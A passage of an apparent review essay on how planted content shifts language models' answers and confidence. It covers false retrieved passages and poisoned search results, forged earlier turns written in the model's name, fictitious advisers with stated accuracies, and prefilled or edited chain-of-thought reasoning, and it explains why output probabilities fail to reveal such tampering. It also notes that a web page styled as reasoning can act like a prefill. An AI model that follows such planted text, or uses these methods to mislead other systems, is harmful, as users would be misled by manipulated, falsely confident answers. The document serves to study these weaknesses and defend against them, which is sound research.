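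Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, lowered the average ECE to 0.35, about half of the improvement. But it also slightly lowered the AUROC, so the models' ratings matched their accuracy better on average but were no more useful for identifying wrong answers. Training on the answers and ratings without the reasoning about passages left the average ECE at 0.41.

These gains are useful, but an ECE of 0.30 is still poor. Liu and colleagues cite 0.25 as the point beyond which calibration is unsatisfactory. They also tested only small open models and short factual answers. A more important weakness for attacks is that the training teaches a model to detect disagreement between passages, but a false page that is the only one to answer the question contradicts nothing else in the context. The model can detect the falsehood only by comparing the page with its existing knowledge.

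### What the model knows against what the document claims

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran an early test of that comparison in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, each with a document containing the answer, and then altered that answer. They raised or lowered numbers by as much as a factor of ten, and changed names and places slightly or absurdly. Miami, for example, might become Fort Lauderdale or "Miameme".

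GPT-4o overrode its own correct answer with a document's false one in 61% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 63%. Claude Opus did so in 31%, and the other three models fell in between, so the abstract's figure of more than 60% applies only to the two GPT models. Models were less likely to accept a value the further it was from the truth, and less likely when they had given their original answer a high token probability. A model's confidence before it reads a document therefore gives some indication of how easily the document will change its answer.

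Newer tests have found a similar spread. For *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) first asked six models each question without a passage to find out what they knew, then gave them a single fluent news-style passage with a planted false answer. An ordinary prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed correct. A second prompt, close to the fallback rules in NOVA, warned that the passage might be misleading. It told the model to put its own knowledge first, and allowed it to use the passage cautiously if it knew nothing about the subject. The table shows how often five of the models adopted the planted answer on events from before their training ended.

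| Model | Known answer: ordinary prompt | Known answer: knowledge first | Unknown answer: ordinary prompt | Unknown answer: knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 22% | 14% | 54% | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 13% | 76% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 30% | 92% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 48% | 93% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74% | 54% | 94% | 85% |

On these older events, putting knowledge first changed accuracy with a true passage by less than one point on every model. These events are the most favorable case for the fallback rule, because the model often has a correct answer to fall back on.

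Questions about recent news are harder. Without a passage, the models answered between 1% and 10% of them correctly. With a false passage and the ordinary prompt, they adopted the planted answer 72% to 94% of the time. Lai and Huang tried the knowledge-first prompt on o4-mini with 902 of these questions. It reduced adoption from 82% to 75% and lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. Both effects were small, probably because the prompt let the model rely on the passage when it lacked the relevant information.

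NOVA's first rule can make a model discard accurate information. Suppose a search returns a true report of yesterday's election and a planted page that names another winner. Under the rule, the model should disregard both and answer from memory, which can't contain the result. It should then report low confidence, and it might be very well calibrated. But an attacker who wanted to keep the model from using the true report would have succeeded.

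Zhou and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B to rely on its own knowledge, which helped it ignore unhelpful documents but made it worse at using helpful ones. They trained it with only unhelpful documents, and the target was the correct answer if the model knew it and "I don't know" if it didn't. With ten unhelpful documents, the share of correct answers and proper refusals rose from 29% to 62%, and the Brier score improved from 0.33 to 0.22. With one helpful document among the ten, that share fell from 86% to 79%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.08 to 0.16.

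A model may also fail to use its own knowledge when told to. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to ignore the supplied passage and answer only from what it knew. The model repeated its earlier answer 89% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 72% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 34% when the contradiction was plausible. Real sources disagree on many of the questions, so the model may have been less certain of its first answer than of a well-known fact. That could explain why GPT-5.2 looks more easily swayed here than GPT-5.1 does in *FutureBench*.

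Asking a model to check the passage can make it more likely to adopt a false answer. One of Lai and Huang's prompts told the model to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then use it as the main basis for its answer. On older events, adoption of planted answers rose from 34% to 87% for o4-mini and from 43% to 75% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also dropped from 92% to 63%, mostly because it declined to answer. A fluent false passage can pass a check for relevance and consistency, and the instruction to rely on it then leads the model to adopt the false answer. On recent events, putting the passage first without any check also increased adoption for all five models tested.

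The *ClashEval* and *FutureBench* adoption rates and the *Task Matters* results describe answers only, not how confident the model is afterwards.

### Confidence with web search on and off

Kale measured confidence in commercial models that can search the web. The study first appeared in 2025, and its current version reports tests from August 2026. The models answered 783 questions about facts from before their training ended, once without web search and once with the option to use it, and gave a confidence number each time.

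| Model | Accuracy: search off → on | ECE: search off → on | Brier score: search off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52% → 85% | 0.10 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% → 75% | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 76% → 91% | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% → 87% | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.41 |

Search made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. Kale attributes the worse calibration to overconfidence caused by access to search, but overconfidence alone can't explain the figures. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time, and confidence can't exceed 100%, so it could be overconfident by at most 9 points on average. Its ECE was 0.17, so some of the error must have come from underconfidence. For Sonnet, wrong answers can account for at most 0.13 of the Brier score of 0.41. The rest would have to come from correct answers with low confidence ratings, typically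 around 43%.

The data may also contain mistakes. Kale counts 418 questions that GPT-5 got wrong without search and then looked up, but an accuracy of 76% leaves only about 192 wrong answers in total. The result is therefore a reason to recheck a confidence threshold after turning on web search, but weak evidence about whether search raises or lowers confidence. Kale also measured calibration only on older facts, not on the recent events for which people most need a search. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

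Ideally, a model would also tell the user when its sources disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues tested this by giving models 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is a good web design technique, and pages on both sides. They split each response into individual claims and counted those that some pages supported and others contradicted. A claim that mentioned both sides did not count as contradicted. The share of contradicted claims was 51% for GPT-5.4-mini, 53% for GPT-5.4-nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Prompts that asked for more balance changed these shares by at most two percentage points in either direction. The study tested the wording of responses and did not measure numerical confidence, but it suggests that readers often can't tell from an answer that the evidence was mixed.

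### Deliberately poisoned collections

None of these studies planted a document in a searchable collection, let a retriever find it, and measured the model's confidence afterwards. NOVA and *FutureBench* put false passages directly into the context, so the results don't show how often an attacker could get a page retrieved. They also don't include pages written specifically to raise or lower a confidence rating.

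The closest measurement comes from another NOVA test, in which Llama received only counterfactual passages, as it might if an attacker's pages filled all the top search results. Its ECE was 0.78, which in practice means most of its answers were wrong and it was highly confident in them. The AUROC was 0.42, so wrong answers tended to have slightly higher confidence than the few correct ones.

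## Earlier answers and outside opinions inserted into the conversation

A retrieved page usually contains some support for its answer, even if the support is false. A conversation can also give a model an answer without support, such as a user's guess, another model's verdict or the model's own earlier reply. Chat programs resend the earlier turns with each new message, and the model has no other record of them, so anyone who can edit those turns can change what the model appears to have said.

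### Hiding a model's first answer from it

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how a model responds to its own earlier answer and to someone else's. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered two-option questions about the latitude of cities, and the researchers recorded its token-probability confidence in each option. A second prompt repeated the exchange, added an adviser's opinion and asked for a final answer. Three parts of that prompt varied:

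- The model's first answer either stayed visible or appeared as "xx".
- The adviser, supposedly another language model trained on the same data, chose the same option or the opposite one, or its answer also appeared as "xx".
- The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%.

Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and a small DeepSeek model answered 500, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, answered 150. The researchers made up the adviser, its answers and its accuracy.

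Unlike a person who has just answered a question, a model has no memory of its answer when the prompt shows "xx" instead. The researchers could therefore record the model's confidence in its first answer and then test it as if it had never answered.

Averaged over the three types of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. The model never changed its answer when it could see it and the adviser's answer was blank. Seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer added no information about the city.

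To check whether the model was simply copying what it saw, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even, a task chosen to be easy enough for the model to always get right, and replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong one. The model dropped the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer, so it was still reading the question. But it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. These rates combine all types of advice and measure only whether the model changed its answer, not how sure it was of the planted answers it kept.

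Planted answers can be much more effective on harder problems. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports more than ten million trials in which an outside source, such as a tool or a user, proposed an answer to one of twelve models. In separate trials, the models were asked whether the proposed answer was correct. On logic problems, models that rejected an answer in this check still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when the source proposed it. Asking a model to check an answer therefore gives little protection if the result doesn't affect what the model does next. Proposed answers were also more persuasive when the model already gave them some probability, so a planted mistake is most dangerous when it resembles one the model tends to make.

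### How far confidence should move

Gemma was right to take some notice of the adviser. Bayes' rule says how much. Suppose a question has two options, the model's belief in B is b, and an adviser with accuracy r chooses A. Then:

new belief in B = b(1 − r) ÷ [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)r]

Suppose a model's belief in B is 80% (b) and an adviser with a stated accuracy of 70% (r) recommends A. Belief in B should fall to (0.80 × 0.30) ÷ (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 63%, so the model should keep its answer with less confidence. If the stated accuracy is 95%, belief in B should fall to 0.04 ÷ 0.23, or about 17%, and the model should switch to A. An adviser with 50% accuracy is guessing, so belief in B should stay at 80%.

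If the 70% adviser had chosen B instead, belief should have risen 10 points to about 90%, compared with a fall of 17 points for opposing advice. Even a perfect reasoner that starts above 50% will therefore move more percentage points when an adviser disagrees. To compare the two cases fairly, Kumaran and colleagues divided each change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes, so a ratio of 1 is ideal.

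| Model | Answers changed by opposing advice: first answer hidden → visible | Response to opposing advice, relative to ideal | Response to supporting advice, relative to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% → 39% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% → 39% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 88% → 84% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 82% → 36% | not measured | not measured |

The ratios are for the hidden condition. In the example, a ratio of 2.58 would turn the 17-point fall into one of about 43 points, lowering belief in B to 37% and changing the answer. The DeepSeek model is missing from the table because it could not use the advice sensibly. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47%) than when the adviser disagreed (34%).

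The points at which Gemma 3 12B switched answers show the same overreaction. A perfect reasoner switches when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, so an adviser with 70% accuracy should overturn any answer held with less than 70% confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not on this adviser's advice at any confidence below 96%. The threshold was 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 77% for one that was only guessing, whose advice should have had no effect.

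After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence ended up about 9 points above the ideal when it could see its own answer, compared with 30 points below when it couldn't. The smaller gap comes from two errors that partly cancel, rather than better judgement. The model is too confident in an answer because it is its own, and it gives too much weight to disagreement. The errors balanced differently in GPT-4o, whose confidence ended up 25 points below the ideal even with its answer visible.

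One possible cause of the overreaction is that models give too little weight to what they thought before the advice. Kawada and Kellis estimated this weight for arithmetic problems, where 1 is ideal, and found values between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, an 80% belief counts as only 64%, and a 70% adviser who disagrees would reduce it to 43%. This can't fully explain Gemma's overreaction, because too little weight on the earlier belief should also have weakened the effect of supporting advice, and that effect was close to ideal.

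### When the adviser's reliability is only a claim

A perfect reasoner would also have been misled in this experiment. Told that the adviser was 95% accurate, it would have lowered its confidence in a correct answer from 80% to 17% when the adviser disagreed, even though the adviser did not exist. Bayes' rule gives the right response to a source of known accuracy, but it takes that accuracy as given, so a system that weighs evidence well still needs to check where the evidence came from.

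The calculation can include doubt about the source. Suppose half of all such messages come from real advisers with 95% accuracy, and the other half from attackers who always name the wrong option. The option named in a message is then correct only 47.5% of the time, and belief in B should rise slightly, to about 82%. But someone has to supply the estimate that half the messages are fake, because the message won't contain it. An agent that has stored a claim that a source is trustworthy also needs an outside estimate of how likely that claim is to be fake.

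*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives a general limit on how much a report can raise the odds of a claim. If the reporter tells the truth with probability q, the report can multiply the odds by at most q ÷ (1 − q), no matter how conclusive the underlying evidence is. If q is 80%, the limit is a factor of four.

Models may not properly use a source's stated accuracy, even when it is low enough to be a warning. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a hint to four-option exam questions that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain option was correct. They ran each question hundreds of times on three reasoning models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to measure how often the models chose each option. All three hints made the named option more likely. The professor had the largest effect, and the dog and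 the friend had about the same effect.

On average, the hint multiplied the odds of the named option by roughly the same factor whatever the model's starting probability. For example, a hint that raises one option from 20% to 50% will typically raise another from 50% to 80%. Bayes' rule also multiplies the odds by a factor, but that factor should depend on how reliable the source is. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its hint should have no effect. A hint from a source that is never right should rule out the named option. When Guo and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma models these accuracy figures, the named option still became substantially more likely. Explicit warnings not to trust the source reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Telling the models that the answer was not a particular option did make that option less likely.

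Gemma 3 12B did better because it deferred more often as the adviser's stated accuracy rose. But both results suggest that naming an answer influences a model beyond what the source's reliability justifies.

A system could instead estimate an adviser's accuracy from its past answers. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) tested this with six advisers that gave varying amounts of misleading information. The estimates were lower for less accurate advisers, but still too high for those that misled most often. This method also requires feedback on which past answers were correct, and an attacker could answer accurately until an important question came up.

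### Whose answer it appears to be

Gemma 3 12B was more likely to keep its first answer when it could see it, but only if the answer was presented as its own. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size and unknown accuracy, it changed the answer in 33.2% of cases, about the same as when the answer was hidden (31.3%).

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar effect on confidence ratings. They showed models a question with an answer, put the answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The table shows how much higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared in the model's turn. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

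| How the model rated the answer | Six open models, MMLU | GPT-5.2, MMLU | Six open models, MMLU without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of judging it true | +16 points | +8 points | +8 points |
| A percentage | +18 points | +11 points | +17 points |
| A phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | +27 points | +22 points | +20 points |

In the multiple-choice test, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's answer. Three of every four were wrong, and many were answers the model would not have chosen, so the test measures the effect of planting an answer in the model's own turn. The confidence ratings for the four options should total 100%. They totaled between 198% and 315%, depending on the rating method, when the answers were placed in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were placed in the user's message.

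If the models had been trying to please the user, they would have given the user's answers higher ratings. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it had good reason to. Some of the difference may come from wording, since the percentage question used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

One recommended method is to move a model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence rating. On the multiple-choice questions, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. Those figures overstate the benefit, because only a quarter of the rated answers were correct, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The version without options is a fairer test, and it showed a reduction of 0.06 to 0.18.

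An attacker has a reason to put a false answer in the model's own turn, because the model is likely to rate it higher there than if it came from a user. However, models sometimes reject fabricated earlier turns as not their own.

The exact wording of a supplied answer also affects a model's confidence in it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) inserted an answer where the model's own guess would normally go and had the model write only the probability that it was correct. The prompt didn't say who had written the answer. Across five open models and four question sets, correct answers got only 5.6 points more confidence than plausible wrong answers to the same questions. The models rated the correct answer lower than the wrong one in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%.

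On one question set, switching between two accepted forms of the same correct answer changed the models' confidence by 11 points, about twice as much as switching from a wrong answer to a right one. The models gave the higher rating to the form closer to how they would have written it. When a model had got a question wrong, it was about as confident in its own wrong answer as in the correct one. Familiarity therefore seems to account for much of the rating. The models could still spot absurd answers, giving those taken from unrelated questions an average confidence of 18%.

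These results make stated confidence a poor check on answers from elsewhere. Kim and Kang found a related problem with token probabilities, which were about 19 points higher for an answer the model had generated under the same prompt than for one generated under a different prompt. A confidence threshold set on a model's own answers may therefore not work for answers from someone else.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

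If a model rates an answer more highly because the answer seems to be its own, the rating may partly measure how willing the model is to stand by that answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this on eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing what would come next. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

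For each confidence measure, Kumaran calculated two AUROC values: one for how well it separated correct answers from incorrect ones, and one for how well it separated answers the model later gave from those it withheld. The second value was higher by 0.16 on average for stated confidence, but the two did not reliably differ for token probabilities.

This gap alone doesn't prove much, because a model that withholds every answer rated below some level will have ratings that predict withholding better than correctness, even if they are honest estimates of correctness. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran took four models that answered without reasoning first and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder predicted whether the model would withhold its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but did no better than chance at predicting correctness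 (0.49). The test depends on token probabilities capturing most of the model's information about whether it is right, which is plausible for these models. In models that reason first, the probability of the final answer is a weaker guide.

Measurements inside Gemma 4 31B supported the same conclusion. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would withhold its answer, with an AUROC of 0.94, from its internal activity just after it answered and before it had been told it could withhold. A classifier that predicted whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66.

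Inserted text could therefore raise a model's stated confidence by making it more committed to an answer, without giving it better reason to think the answer is correct. Kumaran did not plant false answers, so the study doesn't test this directly. The ratings of answers planted in the model's own turn fit this explanation, but also a simpler one, that the model treats its earlier answer as evidence.

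### Open conversation and newer models

Two-option questions make the ideal update easy to calculate, because an adviser who rejects B must choose A. With more possible answers, the adviser's accuracy is no longer enough. In the formula that Kawada and Kellis give, a proposed answer should gain on each alternative by a factor of

r ÷ [(1 − r) × m]

Here r is the source's accuracy, and m is how often it would give this particular answer when it is wrong. With two options, m is 1, and a source that is right 70% of the time gives a factor of 2.3. With four options and evenly spread mistakes, m is one third and the factor is 7. In open conversation, m could be tiny for an unusual answer and large for a popular misconception. An attacker chooses the wrong answer on purpose, so m is close to 1 however unusual the answer is. Ratios such as 2.58 are therefore hard to calculate for ordinary chats,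 where nobody knows r and m.

The direction of the effects seems to carry over to other formats. Kumaran and colleagues described Gemma's behaviour on four-option trivia with a statistical model that included the visible answer and the two kinds of advice. The same statistical model also predicted Gemma's confidence on multiple-choice maths. The higher ratings for a model's own answers also appeared on questions without options, and stated confidence followed commitment on a set of very difficult free-form questions.

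There is less evidence from longer exchanges. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had pairs of models debate a policy over three rounds and privately rate their chances of winning after each. Since only one side can win, the two ratings should add up to about 100%, but the total was higher because both models expected to win. The opponent in a debate gives arguments as well as an answer, so this result doesn't isolate the effects that the two-turn experiment measured.

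*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated patients who had already settled on a wrong diagnosis. Their mistaken belief reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 7 to 9 points and that of GPT-3.5 by 39. Depending on the model, 47% to 81% of errors matched the patient's mistake, compared with 33% expected by chance. The study measured diagnoses but not confidence, so it can't show whether a doctor reviewing only low-confidence cases would have caught the errors.

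These results may not transfer to other models. Most of the models tested are small or old, and the ratings of GPT-5.2, the newest proprietary model in the ownership tests, rose less than the open models' average on the same questions. Models of similar age also differed widely in the two-turn experiment. Gemma 3 12B gave in to opposing advice less than half as often when it could see its own earlier answer, but seeing the answer barely changed the rate for GPT-4o.

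## Prefilled and edited reasoning

A planted answer gives a model a conclusion without any reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so anyone who can edit that text can also insert wrong steps.

### How a model continues text it did not write

Before answering, a reasoning model writes intermediate text, often called a chain of thought, in which it tries approaches and checks results. Markers show where this text begins and ends. OpenAI says it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer in the same way. The essay *What Is Reasoning* describes the place where reasoning goes as a convention the model learns in training.

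To prefill the reasoning, a caller inserts the opening marker and some text but leaves out the closing marker. The model computes its next token from everything before it without any record of who wrote which words, so it continues from the inserted text much as it would from its own. To edit the reasoning, the caller stops the model partway, changes a step and deletes whatever came after it. When restarted, the model continues from the changed step in the same way.

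A short calculation shows why this matters for confidence. The probability of an answer a to a question q is an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

Suppose a model reasons its way to answer A in 70% of runs and to B in 30%, then assigns a token probability of 0.99 to whichever answer it reached. Ten runs will produce about seven As and three Bs, which correctly suggests doubt. Then someone inserts the start of an argument for B into the model's reasoning, and the model abandons it in only 5% of runs. Nearly all of the ten runs now end in B, so their agreement suggests near-certainty. The token probability of the final answer is 0.99 both before and after the attack, so it doesn't reveal the tampering.

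### Who can supply the text

Anyone who runs an open model controls all the text the model reads. That includes companies that host open models for others, whose customers may see only the final answer.

Providers that sell access to their own models have different rules on prefilling. DeepSeek's API reference, *Chat Completions API*, lists a test feature that lets a caller write the start of the model's answer and also its reasoning. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a page from LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many providers, also lists Mistral as accepting a caller's opening words for an answer.

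Anthropic, by contrast, has restricted prefilling. In 2025 its guide *Prefill Claude's response* recommended prefilling as a powerful way to control format and tone, though prefilling did not work with extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, only Claude 4.5 and earlier models now accept a prefill, and newer ones return an error. On the older models, a prefill switches reasoning off, so a caller can start the visible answer but not the hidden reasoning. Callers can still write whole earlier replies in Claude's name on any model, so the planted answers described in the previous section remain possible.

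Anthropic and OpenAI also encrypt the reasoning they return to callers. The caller's program sends the encrypted block back with the next message, and neither the programmer nor the user can read or rewrite it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further check that rejects a request if someone has changed the instructions, tools or messages before a block of reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that the check has applied to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 since their launch on November 9. On four slightly older models, it covers only accounts created since August 31. Developers can choose to have the affected reasoning removed instead of receiving an error, and the model then answers without it.

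The check is meant to stop distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's reasoning without permission, but it also makes tampering harder. Google's protection is narrower. *Thought signatures* says that Gemini 3 models require a signature on the tool calls they made in the current turn, but Google does not check earlier turns.

None of these rules prevents a model from reading outside text while it reasons. OpenAI's models can reason between tool calls, so a model may read a web page partway through its reasoning. The page's text is tagged as tool output and is not a prefill. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models recognise roles more by writing style than by tags, so a page written like a chain of thought may have some of the same effect as a prefill.

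### Changing one step

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested what happens when a single step goes wrong. They collected the reasoning of nine open models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, on 600 maths problems that every model had solved. They interrupted each chain of reasoning at five points, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way through, and made one of seven edits. The same model then continued from the edit eight times. With 231 science problems and 326 logic problems added, the experiment produced about 2.9 million continuations.

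The table shows how each edit changed the length of the model's own reasoning compared with the original. The medians and ranges are calculated from the nine models' averages.

| Edit | What the researchers did | Median change in length | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | Added a valid next step from another model | +6% | 0% to +404% |
| Paraphrase | Had another model reword all the reasoning so far | −37% | −62% to +331% |
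| Random characters | Scattered them through the last step until it was unreadable | +18% | +6% to +502% |
| Wikipedia text | Replaced the last step with an unrelated paragraph | +158% | +53% to +665% |
| Wrong step | Added a plausible step with an error in it | +16% | +9% to +390% |
| False fact | Added an invented mathematical statement | +20% | +11% to +392% |
| Unrelated reasoning | Replaced the last step with the start of reasoning on another topic | +35% | +21% to +441% |

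Most models usually recovered from the edits. The main measure was the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer, and it was close to 100% for most models and edits. The smallest model did worst. Early edits did more harm than late ones, which makes sense because a model interrupted 10% of the way through has little correct work of its own to rely on.

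The strongest models remained accurate even after repeated errors. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps and let the model write one paragraph after each. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and the smallest model's from 63% to 46%. Some of the smallest model's failures are probably unrelated to the edits, since a weak model may well fail on a problem it has solved before.

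A model's overall ability seems to matter more than which model wrote the reasoning it continues. In another test, the researchers had a different model take over after the edit. QwQ still solved 97% of the problems when it took over from the smallest model. The smallest model solved 67% when it took over from QwQ, barely more than the 65% it solved when continuing its own reasoning.

Recovery can take a lot of extra reasoning. After the Wikipedia paragraph, six of the nine models more than doubled the length of their reasoning. The average increase was 229%, but two models with increases above 600% account for much of that. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much as before even when the inserted step was correct. For that model, the interruption itself seems to have caused the increase, regardless of the inserted text's content.

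### What "wait" does

Models often wrote something like "wait" right after an edit and then questioned the preceding text. After the Wikipedia paragraph, for example, one model wrote that the text was about slavery while its problem was about a two-digit number, and then went back to the problem.

To measure this, von Recum and colleagues had a language model read the 20 sentences after each edit and mark those suggesting that the earlier reasoning was wrong or irrelevant. In unedited reasoning, the model marked 15% of sentences. The share rose sharply after an edit, most after noise and errors, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in runs that ended in a correct answer.

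Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewritten text kept the reasoning steps but dropped most of the hesitation, leaving doubt in only 7% of sentences. The model then continued in the same assured tone, with doubt in 8% of sentences. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, even though it added no deliberate mistakes. A reader judging the model's certainty from the paraphrased reasoning would therefore see less doubt when the model was more likely to be wrong.

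The researchers think accuracy falls because the doubt is missing. This is plausible, but paraphrasing changed other things too. It altered all the reasoning up to the point of the edit, while the other edits altered only the last step. A check by GPT-5.1 found that 7% of the maths paraphrases and 8% of the logic ones were not equivalent to the original, so lost details may explain part of the drop.

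A more direct test added the word "Wait" after each edit to see whether more runs recovered. The table shows the change in recovery on the logic problems, averaged over the models.

| Edit | "Wait" added at the 10% mark | "Wait" added at the 90% mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated reasoning | +20.5 points | +6.7 points |
| Wikipedia text | +3.2 points | +1.4 points |
| Paraphrase | +3.0 points | +0.2 points |
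| False fact | +1.1 points | +0.4 points |
| Wrong step | +0.9 points | +0.6 points |

The word helped a lot when the model had started on a different topic. It helped little after wrong steps and false facts, where most models had little room to improve. The gain after paraphrasing was real but small, so either restoring one expression of doubt doesn't make up for removing the others, or doubt is only part of the explanation.

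### Starting with someone else's reasoning

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, came to a much less reassuring conclusion. They inserted text at the very start of the reasoning, before the model had written anything. There were four kinds:

- rambling with no information about the problem;
- reasoning about a completely different question;
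- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question;
- an attempt at the right question that contained errors and reached a wrong answer.

The main tests used five DeepSeek R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions in maths, science and coding. When asked whether a piece of reasoning was useful, most models were good at recognising rambling and irrelevant text but much worse at recognising incorrect solutions, which takes about as much work as solving the problem.

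When the same text opened the model's own reasoning, accuracy fell for all four kinds, by up to 92% of its original level. The large models had identified irrelevant reasoning almost perfectly, yet they often went on solving the other problem. Kawada and Kellis similarly found that models adopted proposed answers they had rejected in a separate check.

Larger models didn't do better either. When Yang and colleagues kept only the first tenth of the irrelevant reasoning, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. They found a similar pattern in two other model families. This may be because larger models are better at continuing a line of thought, even when it's the wrong one.

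Reconsidering was also less useful here. The researchers read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after short irrelevant text. In 29 of them, the model had stopped to reconsider at least once, but it had only rechecked details of the wrong problem. Adding a sentence that prompted the model to think again raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the injected text was an incorrect solution or full-length reasoning about an altered question, but accuracy on those two kinds still reached at most about half its normal level. An instruction in the original prompt to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

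The choice of models can't explain the gap between the two studies, because several R1-Distill models and EXAONE Deep 32B appear in both. The amount of inserted text matters more. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step and, except when paraphrasing, left the model's own correct work, which usually restates the question, above it. Yang and colleagues gave the model none of its own work, and their longest insertions were complete solutions with a final answer, which left the model little to do except repeat the result. The questions also differed, because von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved.

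The two designs' results are closer where their setups are most alike. Inserting unrelated reasoning at the 10% mark is similar to starting with a short irrelevant thought. Adding "Wait" there raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points on average, so the average rate without it was at most 79.5%.

Von Recum and colleagues consider the 2025 setup less realistic because the inserted text replaces the model's own reasoning and resembles an attack on the prompt. The objection is fair for occasional slips or faulty tool results. But a caller who can prefill reasoning can write as much as they like, so the 2025 study is more relevant to that case. Both studies used open models. Yang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the providers don't give callers access to the reasoning.

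### Noticing an edit and resisting it

A model could also protect itself by recognising that it did not write the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with questions about harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbuster games. They wrote 1,527 questions, asked each in seven wordings, and kept only those on which a model always chose the same option. They then inserted reasoning that favoured the other option, cut it off mid-sentence and let the model continue.

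They recorded two outcomes. A model resisted if its final position did not match the inserted reasoning. It detected the edit if, asked afterwards whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else, it answered yes. The detection score is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to edited and unedited cases:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of edited cases flagged + share of unedited cases left alone)

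Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. It never flagged its own text, so this score means it flagged about 35% of the edits. It resisted 48.6% of the edits. The table breaks these results down, with two of the four cells calculated from the other published figures.

| | Flagged the inserted text | Took the text for its own |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to its usual preference | 24% | 25% |
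| Went along with the inserted reasoning | 11% | 40% |

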